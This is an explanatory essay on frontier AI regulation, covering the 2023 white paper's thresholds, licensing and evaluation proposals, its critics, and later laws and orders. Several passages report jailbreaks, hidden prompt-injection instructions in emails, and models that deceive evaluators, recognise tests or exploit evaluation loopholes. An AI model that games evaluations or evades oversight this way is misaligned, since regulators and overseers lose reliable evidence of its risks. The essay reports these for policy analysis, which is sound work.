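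Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, wanted to keep a word to distinguish an AI that does what its designers wanted from one that does not. That seems right, since engineers need the distinction. But Byrnes also described a case that is neither accident nor misuse, in which two countries each tell a powerful AI to win a war, both systems obey, and everyone dies in the crossfire. He agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for risks on that scale. I think Krueger is right about the dichotomy and Shah is right about blame, since pressure explains why Uber's engineers switched off the brake but doesn't excuse them.

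Kilian's classification in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) built on Clarke's two groups. He distinguished antecedent structural causes, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model, from antecedent AI system causes, such as social media algorithms that polarise voters. He added a third category for harmful feedback loops, because he thought these did the most to drive escalation. He noted that all sides had considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable before the First World War, but once one side used it, the others followed.

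The feedback loops are a useful addition, since neither of Clarke's groups describes a self-reinforcing process. Kilian's classification of risks works less well. He counts the use of an AI system to design a bioweapon as a structural risk with an AI system cause, although it is the standard example of misuse. He places the gradual handover of human decisions to AI under structural causes, but his explanation relies on a feedback loop in which a system's outputs become its next inputs. He admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, in which case the word "structural" can't distinguish one set of risks from another.

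The question that Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked about risks in 2019 is still useful when applied to remedies: how much would it help if only one party behaved better? In the two-developer illustration of the structural claim, it would help only a little. At the equilibrium, both developers have a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If A alone switches to total safety and B does not change, the chance of disaster falls only to about 44 per cent, and A's expected payoff drops from 0.25 to about 0.13.

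But if B can see that A has committed itself, B no longer needs to cut safety so deeply to win. Its best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent, and A's payoff is 0.33, higher than in the race. In this model, one developer can therefore do a great deal to reduce the risk if others can check its promise and it can't secretly break it. A is always tempted to break it, since secretly cutting its own safety would raise its payoff further. A law that binds A would hold it to the promise even if B is in another country, and a rule that binds both developers to total safety would remove the risk from the model.

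## How the 2023 proposal for regulating frontier models works

The race model leaves out questions a legislator would have to settle first: which developers a rule covers, what counts as safe, and who checks. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) addressed these questions for a national regulator in *Frontier AI Regulation*, focusing mostly on the United States. The white paper has 24 authors, from research centres, universities, a law firm and AI companies, and presents its recommendations as initial proposals. Some parts are specific enough to apply to a particular model, but others, including the legal definition of what the rules cover, list options and their drawbacks.

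### Models that could be dangerous

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Severe risks are those of significant physical harm, or of disruption to key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. A model would qualify if it could let a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, spread persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader with little instruction, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control by deceiving people.

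"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because several of the proposed rules apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper says that no foundation model in use in 2023 seemed to have such capabilities. But because nobody could reliably predict when they would emerge, it recommends that regulators assume the next generation of models might have them.

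The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. For example, researchers once used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Ordinary laws apply more easily to people who build a system for that purpose, because they intend or at least foresee the harm, whereas a foundation model's developer may create the same ability without intending or noticing it.

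### Three problems for a regulator

Many AI laws and proposals in 2023 based their rules on where people used a system, with stricter rules for policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this approach would miss some of the worst risks from foundation models.

"Frontier AI Regulation" describes an "unexpected capabilities problem." A language model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly. Critics had called these jumps a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring, since progress looks smoother if nearly correct answers earn partial credit. The paper replies that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a car crashes, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure will predict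 them. This shows that developers can't forecast abilities well, which is all the case for regulation needs, though it doesn't show that the abilities really jump.

A model's abilities also change after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems, and a model with a calculator and a search engine can do things it can't do alone. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

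The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably control what a model does once people use it. Users "jailbreak" models with prompts that get around their training to refuse harmful requests. Attackers can also hide instructions in text a model reads, such as an email that makes an AI assistant send its owner's private data to a stranger. The same output can also be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer never sees, such as whether polished copy is meant for a company's staff newsletter or a disinformation campaign.

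The proliferation problem is that others can copy an advanced model or build one like it. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta shared its LLaMA model only with researchers who applied for access, but within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. Stanford researchers then adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, although later work found that the imitation fell short of the original. Other models took longer to copy. Two years after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, another group published a model about as good. Anderljung and his co-authors admitted that their cases weren't necessarily typical and that some were benign.

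The problems make each other worse, because a company may release a model with a dangerous ability without knowing it, fail to stop people from using that ability, and have no way to take the model back. Rules that apply only when a hospital or police force starts using the model come too late, so the proposed rules start before release and, in some versions, before training.

### Standards, information and four ways to enforce them

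The proposal has three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards, the practices a developer must follow when building or releasing a model. AI companies would try out practices with academics and civil society. The useful ones would become recognised standards, which governments could later turn into law. Governments could help by funding research on testing and by asking for tested systems when they buy AI.

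Another building block is visibility, meaning that the regulator knows what developers are doing. Anderljung and colleagues listed voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to provide it. They also warned that spies and thieves would want the regulator's files, so the regulator should collect only the information it needs and let few people see it.

The last building block is compliance, and here the options get steadily stricter.

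The mildest way to get companies to follow the standards is self-regulation with voluntary certification. Companies comply because customers or investors want them to, and an industry body or independent assessor confirms that they do. This creates auditors and habits that stricter rules would need later, but the white paper concludes that it would probably not be enough on its own.

The next step is a supervisory authority like those that police financial markets. The standards become compulsory, and the authority can demand information, inspect sites and order audits. It can publicly name companies that break the rules, fine them, and in extreme cases bar them from the market. Most of these penalties come after the violation.

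Under a licence to deploy, a company would need permission before releasing a frontier model widely, much as drug makers need approval before selling a medicine. It would have to show that it met the standards, and would lose the licence if it stopped meeting them.

The strictest option adds a licence to develop, which a company would need before training the model. This would cover risks that arise before release, since thieves can steal a model, and companies use new models internally and try them out on paid testers long before the public sees them. Some companies may never release a model and sell only what it invents. To get the licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. The closest precedents in the paper are US rules that require a special certificate before anyone tests an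 experimental aircraft, and that require most laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens to register, control access and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought it might well be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023. They also wanted governments to invest first in standards and tests, so that it would be clear what a licence applicant must prove, and to keep the requirements up to date. The regulator needs its own experts, because otherwise it depends on the companies for knowledge and risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The suggested protections include a waiting period before officials take jobs in industry and subsidies to help smaller developers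 comply.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager for GovAI, still listed as an open question whether licensing was warranted and feasible right away. But Jess Whittlestone, one of the proposal's six lead authors, said in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch* that some form of licensing would probably be needed. She wanted competition rules alongside it. She also wanted companies to be legally liable for some harms even when they had met every licence condition, because otherwise she thought the conditions could become a box-ticking exercise.

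### What a developer would have to do

The white paper proposes four minimum standards for developers, whichever way the government enforces them.

1. Assess the risks thoroughly, by testing which dangerous capabilities the model has and how reliably it does what its developer or user intends (its controllability).
2. Let outside experts examine the model, with enough skill, access, time and money to do it properly.
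3. Follow a fixed protocol that links the assessed risk to the conditions of release.
4. Keep watching after release, and reassess when new information arrives.

Developers would run the tests during training and just after it. A capability counts as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could already do, so repeating weapon-making instructions found in any library would not count. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the tests of 2023 were immature. In most of them, experts picked a bad behaviour and tried by hand to get the model to produce it.

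The protocol for release has four levels:

| Assessed risk | Example in the white paper | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions, but not all the harder ones | Releases it with no extra restrictions under these rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits who can get the weights and watches closely, perhaps for 12 months |
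| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but can also predict pathogens that would evade them | Checks customers' identities, restricts fine-tuning (further training on new data), bans some uses and tests the safeguards |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | Does not release it, secures it against theft and considers deleting it |

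The protocol's weak point is that it separates its two riskiest levels by the phrase "sufficiently high confidence" without specifying how much confidence is enough or who decides.

After release, the developer might repeat a lighter assessment every three months and before every large update, and it needs the technical and legal ability to withdraw the model quickly. The white paper suggests stricter practices for later, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between models. One way to measure a jump is to compare a new model's training compute with that of the largest model already known to be safe.

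### Two supports from the spring of 2023

The four standards drew on a survey that seven GovAI researchers published that May in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They sent 92 experts 50 statements about what laboratories that aim to build AGI should do, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average was 1.39. On a typical statement, 85 per cent agreed and under 5 per cent disagreed. As many as 98 per cent thought laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use their models and hire outside red teams. The July paper cites several of these figures to support its standards.

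The survey found real agreement, but within a small circle. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their list of invitees probably favoured experts they knew, that the people who chose to answer may have differed from those who did not, and that few invitees came from fields such as aviation or nuclear safety. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI laboratories. Seven of the 33 who let the researchers publish their names went on to co-write the July paper, so the survey results it cited partly reflected its own writers' opinions. Broad wording also made it easier to agree with statements such as that a laboratory should take "extensive measures" to assess risk, and the researchers suspected that more specific statements would have got less support.

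None of the 50 statements mentioned licensing. The closest were that laboratories should register large training runs with a government body (average 1.1) and notify one before deploying a powerful model (0.9), and both were among the eight least popular. Respondents from AGI laboratories gave the notification statement an average of 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics, but there were too few respondents for the difference to be statistically significant. The statement that drew the most disagreement, 16 per cent, was that laboratories should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one. The July paper lists a similar idea among its stricter practices for later.

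The other supporting paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), explains how the tests should work. It separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specific harmful things, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do them. It lists nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyberattacks, political strategy, acquiring weapons, and the ability to copy itself to other computers and pay for its own running costs. Its examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

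"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a model be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims itself. The developer of such a model would have to show that its safeguards will hold and that the model will behave as intended.

Shevlane and colleagues give evaluations a larger role during training than the July paper does. Before a big run, the developer would study smaller models for early warnings. If the results were worrying enough, it would delay or pause the run, then investigate the cause, change the data or training method, or train a weaker model. They add that in a mature system, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or regulator.

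Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluations could fail or do harm. Some early tests already existed, such as those by ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that checked whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread on their own. But researchers took many months after GPT-3's release to find that step-by-step prompting made it much more capable, so a test on the day of release can miss a lot. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well for that reason alone, a problem Dafoe had raised in his 2018 agenda. Developers could also train their models to pass, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests. Sharing the results might speed up a race, because a company that learns it is behind may cut back on safety to catch up. They concluded that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient. They left out structural risks because those depend so much on things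 outside the model.

Together, these sources make a good case that laboratories should run such tests, but a much weaker one that a government can rely on the results when deciding whether to grant a licence. Both groups of researchers said the methods needed more work.

### Where the rules start: 10^26 operations

To apply these rules, a regulator has to know which models they cover, ideally before anyone trains them. A definition based on dangerous capabilities is circular, because the regulator must assess a model's danger to find out whether it may require an assessment. Appendix A of the white paper therefore discusses using training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities.

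People count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The example threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need to run non-stop for about 116 days to reach it. Anderljung and colleagues thought the threshold was perhaps more than anyone had used for a model by then, and estimated that the computing would cost around $100 million or more.

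The threshold in the appendix has two possible uses. It could bring every foundation model above it under the rules, so that the regulator would not have to argue about each large model. Alternatively, it could exempt every model below it, which would reassure universities and small companies, and leave the regulator to decide which models above it to regulate.

A compute threshold is simple and objective, and a developer can work out from its plans whether it will cross the line. Models trained with more compute also tend to have broader and deeper abilities, and companies that can afford that much computing can afford to comply. The weaknesses listed in the appendix and elsewhere in the paper are serious, though:

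- Algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing buys more capability each year. If efficiency doubled every year, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP three years later would match one trained with 10^26 today. The threshold could fall by a formula to compensate, as some sums in American law rise with inflation.
- Someone could take an open model from below the line and train it further until it crossed. One remedy would be light rules on publishing models trained with ten or a hundred times less compute than the threshold.
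- Better data or a new idea can produce a leading model with less computing, and a model above the line may turn out to be harmless.

Anderljung and colleagues also considered covering only models likely to outperform those already known to be safe. This would narrow the rules as knowledge grew, but it requires forecasting how a new model will perform, which the unexpected capabilities problem makes difficult. They found none of the options fully satisfying and made no definite recommendation. The 10^26 figure is therefore an illustration, not a claim about where danger begins.

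### One model through the whole procedure

Suppose a company plans to build a general-purpose assistant called Heron in a country that has adopted the full proposal, including both kinds of licence. The company and its results are invented, but the steps follow the white paper.

The company plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it knows before training starts that the rules cover Heron. It applies for a licence to develop and shows the regulator its security measures, incident register and risk assessment. It also trains small versions to predict what Heron will be able to do, and these are poor at virology.

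Partway through training, the company tests a saved copy and finds that Heron is now good at virology. The small versions had shown no sign of this ability. The July paper has no rule that would make the company stop training at this point. Shevlane and colleagues would have the company consider pausing until it understands what happened.

When training ends, the full assessment shows that Heron can help design vaccines and also predict which variants of a virus would escape a vaccine. The testers conclude that a determined person could not learn which variants would escape without Heron, so the capability counts as dangerous. Heron usually refuses harmful requests, but outside red-teamers get past the refusals by disguising what they want.

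Heron has severe risks and valuable uses. The company applies for a licence to deploy it only to vetted vaccine researchers, with identity checks and no fine-tuning by customers. If the red-teamers can still get the dangerous predictions from this version, the regulator ought to refuse, because it cannot be confident enough in the safeguards. Suppose the red-teamers can't, and the regulator grants the licence.

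Three months later, the company repeats the assessment. Some customers have connected Heron to software that orders genetic material, and the combination can carry out every step from designing a pathogen to having it made. Heron has barely changed, but it now belongs at the highest risk level. The company withdraws it, locks down the weights and considers deleting them. It can withdraw Heron only because the model runs on its own servers and the weights were never published.

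If the company had decided to skip the virology tests because a rival was about to launch, the consequences would depend on how the government enforced the standards.

| Enforcement | What happens if the company skips the tests |
|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | It launches Heron and loses its certificate, if it had one |
| Supervisory authority | It launches Heron, and the authority can then investigate, publish its name, fine it or bar it from the market |
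| Licence to deploy | It can't launch lawfully, but Heron exists, and staff or thieves could use it |
| Licence to develop | It can't launch lawfully either, and it had to prove its security before training began |

A fine deters a developer in a race only if it exceeds the value of winning, which is doubtful when that value is very large. If developers need a licence to deploy, the regulator can withhold the gains from winning, at least within its jurisdiction.

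### Critics who wanted more

Readers who worry about human extinction found the proposal timid. In an online discussion soon after publication, one critic pointed to the white paper's example of an especially egregious offender, a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage, and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. The suggested response is to deny the company access to the market or consider more severe penalties. The critic replied that if a model could kill everyone, a regulator can't allow even one violation, and that naming companies and fining them is hopeless as a safeguard.

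The example comes from the passage on supervisory authorities, where penalties mostly come after the violation. Licensing answers the objection better because it requires permission beforehand. But the critic is right that the paper recommends licensing hesitantly and doesn't say when a developer must stop a training run. In the GovAI survey, 93 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues cite that figure in a footnote but include no such rule among their minimum standards.

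Anderljung replied in the same discussion and largely conceded the point. He thought the world would need something like licences or advance approval for deploying models, and ideally for training especially risky ones. Cloud companies might have to check that anyone buying a large amount of computing had a licence. He wrote that "the more intense versions of what's proposed in the paper" were needed, but he also saw problems with imposing rules while the requirements were still so undeveloped. He saw the paper's main purpose as getting a broad coalition to make the case for regulation, and he accepted that having so many co-authors often meant weaker recommendations. Another co-author answered that perfect compliance doesn't exist and wasn't needed yet. He wanted an ordinary regulatory process in place before models became capable enough to threaten everyone.

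The caution about licensing is partly a compromise among 24 people, so it isn't necessarily the lead author's own estimate of what safety requires.

### Critics who wanted less

Four days after the white paper came out, Jeremy Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or backfire, partly by concentrating power. Howard, a machine-learning researcher who teaches through his site fast.ai, was among the people Anderljung and colleagues had thanked for feedback. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than its development, and to help society defend itself by keeping the technology open.

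Howard made this point more precise a year later in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which distinguishes releasing a model (publishing it for others to run) from deploying it in a product or online service. The big companies mostly deploy their models, so a law regulating release would leave them alone and restrict everyone who publishes models openly.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", published in July 2023, counts online services, chatbots and open publication all as deployment, so its rules would cover the big companies too. It calls open models an important public good and proposes restricting only the frontier ones. But when assessors find nothing severe and are merely unsure, the protocol requires the developer to limit who gets the weights and watch for new risks, perhaps for a year. Nobody can do that with a model that anyone can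 download, so in practice uncertainty alone would keep an open developer from publishing, while a company with an online service could still offer its model. The suggested rules for models somewhat below the compute threshold would also apply to open publication.

In June 2023, a month before the white paper, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a post titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued against the general idea of letting only licensed companies build the most advanced models. They thought governments could not enforce it, and that it would only benefit the companies already in the lead.

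These two complaints can both hold if law-abiding newcomers obey the rules while criminals and foreign rivals do not. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since a rule that nobody enforces does not protect anyone from competition. Anderljung and colleagues accept the central point of the feasibility argument. Their system relies on advanced models continuing to need a great deal of money and computing. If millions of people could build one, they write, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defences.

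The white paper does not fully resolve a tension in its case for regulation. The faster others can copy a model, the more reason there is to control it, but the less time the control lasts. According to the paper, newly announced results usually took one or two years to reproduce. Licensing the leading developers would therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a year or two. That delay is worth having if governments use it to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

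Kapoor and Narayanan also make a more fundamental objection, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), that safety isn't a property of a model at all. They compare the search for an AI model that nobody can misuse to an attempt to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The July paper partly agrees, saying that risk depends on context, on what people can already do without the model and on how well society can defend itself, but it still sorts models into risk levels. On persuasive writing, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is more convincing than the paper's, because the words in an advertisement and in propaganda may be identical. Their argument is less convincing for a model that can design a pandemic pathogen and order it, since few people have a legitimate need for that, and refusing to release the model would prevent some harm whoever the users were.

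Lawyers and political scientists have raised narrower problems. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that there is no obvious or neutral way to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule, and that doing so is sometimes technically impossible. It favors reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, both of which the July proposal already includes as ways to inform the regulator.

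Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compared the regulation of frontier AI with that of medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug after its maker has run a minimum set of experiments. They found that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly in several ways, because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. The white paper had acknowledged the difficulty of definition, and its proposed reassessments every three months partly address the problem of a product that keeps changing.

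Licensing also raises constitutional questions in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may give models some protection but does not rule out regulation. The right to fair procedure would require the government to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. Whoever drafts the law would have to address these problems, but they don't seem likely to prevent licensing.

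Others worried that licensing would crowd out other policies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing alone insufficient, especially if it applies only above such a threshold. The July proposal also calls for frontier regulation to be one part of a wider set of policies, and for urgent attention to the harms of existing AI systems.

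### The word "frontier"

The AI ethicist Gina Helfrich has objected to the term "frontier AI". The word "frontier" suggests explorers pushing into unclaimed land, which is a flattering image for companies with large computing budgets.

The word "frontier" also fits the July definition poorly, because it describes a model's position while the definition is about danger. Two months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had used the word for models that match, nearly match or exceed the abilities of the best existing ones and also differ from them in some way, whether or not they are dangerous. Some of the July authors preferred a similar definition, based on whether a developer is trying to create new and broad abilities. The majority tied the word to severe risk so that the rules would stay connected to their purpose. They had avoided the obvious alternative, "general-purpose AI", because the European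 Union's draft AI law already used it for a broader class of systems.

The name "frontier model" could mislead a regulator. As algorithms improve, a model well behind the leaders may become able to do serious harm, and it would still meet the July definition. Officials who took the name literally would watch only the newest and largest models.

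## Which parts of the proposal governments and companies adopted

By November 2026 governments had adopted most of the white paper's proposals for making developers disclose what they are doing, but almost none of those that would make them wait for permission. Companies still largely decided when a model was too dangerous to release.

| Part of the 2023 proposal | Adopted form | Date |
|---|---|---|
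| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations in a US executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| | 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, 10^26 in California's SB 53 | In force August 2025 and January 2026 |
| Reporting to regulators | Notices to the European Commission, incident reports to California officials | Same dates |
| | Similar reports in New York | January 2027 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests by a British government institute, with the developer's consent | Since November 2023 |
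| | A legal duty on makers of the largest models in the EU | August 2025 |
| Outside scrutiny | Voluntary access for government testers, voluntary auditors under a White House accord | Since 2023, September 2026 |
| | Compulsory audits in Illinois | From 2028 |
| Release rules tied to assessed risk | Frameworks that companies write for themselves | Since September 2023 |
| Sanctions | Fines in California, fines and withdrawal from the market in the EU | January 2026, August 2026 |
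| Licensing | No general scheme; one export-licence order covering Anthropic's top models | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

### Who has to report, and from what size

Less than four months after the white paper came out, its example threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In it, he directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training a model above that threshold or planned to. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft, and who held the weights. They also had to report red-team results, including whether the model made biological weapons easier to get or could copy itself.

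The order went further than the white paper in two places. It lowered the threshold to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws because the models are narrow. It also required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report it, even if they were not training anything. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, and a cluster running at that speed would pass 10^26 operations in under 12 days. But the reporting rule set no safety standard for models to meet. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the White House (2025) notified Congress of this in March.

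The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations used in training, a tenth of the one in the US executive order. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The Commission then presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must meet requirements on testing, security and incident reporting. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

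California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the computing a developer later uses for fine-tuning and other changes. This is a sensible fix, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. They also found that developers get better results by letting a model use more computing on each answer, which a training threshold does not capture.

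SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell state officials about critical safety incidents. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damage of $1 billion, as quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. According to Brookings, much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do.

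New York dropped the stricter parts of the proposal from its RAISE Act. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version harmonised New York's rules with California's, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes both laws as "trust but verify", based mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

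The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The white paper similarly warned against regulating too early, but it presented disclosure as a step toward enforced standards, whereas under SB 53 each company still writes its own.

The federal government has stopped using compute as the trigger. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a category called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability in cyber operations. This is close to an option in the white paper's appendix, in which an expert regulator keeps a list of dangerous capabilities. It has the drawback described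 there, that a developer can't know before training whether the rule will cover its model. It also leaves out biological weapons.

### Tests, and who runs them

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time it hosted the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. The developers agree to these tests, and the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

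The United States has similar arrangements. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, gets access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not require anyone to publish the results. Order 14409 adds a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. When the framework was nearly final, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether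 it was truly voluntary as an open question.

The EU requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, also expects them in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. These provisions are the nearest legal equivalent of the white paper's first two minimum standards.

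Elsewhere, outside scrutiny is not yet compulsory. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described it that day as an accord to "self-police".

The tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Shevlane and colleagues had warned of this in 2023. Governments have built institutions around these tests, and any rule that depends on a model passing them is now weaker.

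### Release rules and the cost of breaking them

The white paper's four-level release protocol has come closest to adoption in companies' own frameworks, which set out what a developer will do as its models become more capable. These frameworks typically name capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the white paper. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

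The frameworks have affected at least some releases. Several companies shipped new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The white paper's protocol recommends similar caution when an assessment is inconclusive.

But a company can rewrite its own framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same reasoning appears in Dafoe's 2018 illustration of a race, where only a laboratory with a long lead has time for the safety work. The change supports the white paper's judgement that self-regulation would probably not be enough. It also counts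 against relying on a law like SB 53 to hold companies to such pledges, because the law makes companies publish and follow their own frameworks but does not stop them from weakening those frameworks.

The EU code goes further. Its signatories agree to decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and to develop, release or use a model only if the risk is acceptable. They still set the level themselves, but the Commission can examine how they set it.

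Penalties differ widely between California and the EU. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that. This is unlikely to change the mind of a developer that thinks it is in a race. In the EU, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Of the measures governments have adopted, these powers most resemble the white paper's supervisory authority, which would also act after a model's release.

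### Eighteen days of licensing

No government appears to license frontier models as the white paper described, by requiring developers to prove that they meet safety standards before training or releasing a model. China comes closest to having a standing scheme. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could sway public opinion, and in practice they wait for registration before launching. But the rule covers services of any size, and much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, so a small chatbot may need approval while a dangerous model used only inside a company does not.

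In the United States, Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's part on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days after the signing, his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed a licence requirement on one company.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even its own employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic shut off access for all customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter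 to Lutnick, described the measure as a licence requirement for the public distribution of a frontier model. On 30 June, Lutnick told the company in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The episode had little else in common with the white paper's licensing. The government did not publish its order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the most likely basis was a 2018 export-control act, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Commerce has often used that power for chips bound for China. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the restriction depended on the user's nationality, not on what the model might do. Anderljung and colleagues had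 wanted governments to develop standards and tests first. They had also listed among the risks of their own proposal that narrow political interests could abuse the government's authority to hold back a model. Because the reasons are secret, outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. The case shows that the US government can halt a leading model within a day but has no agreed procedure for deciding when it should.

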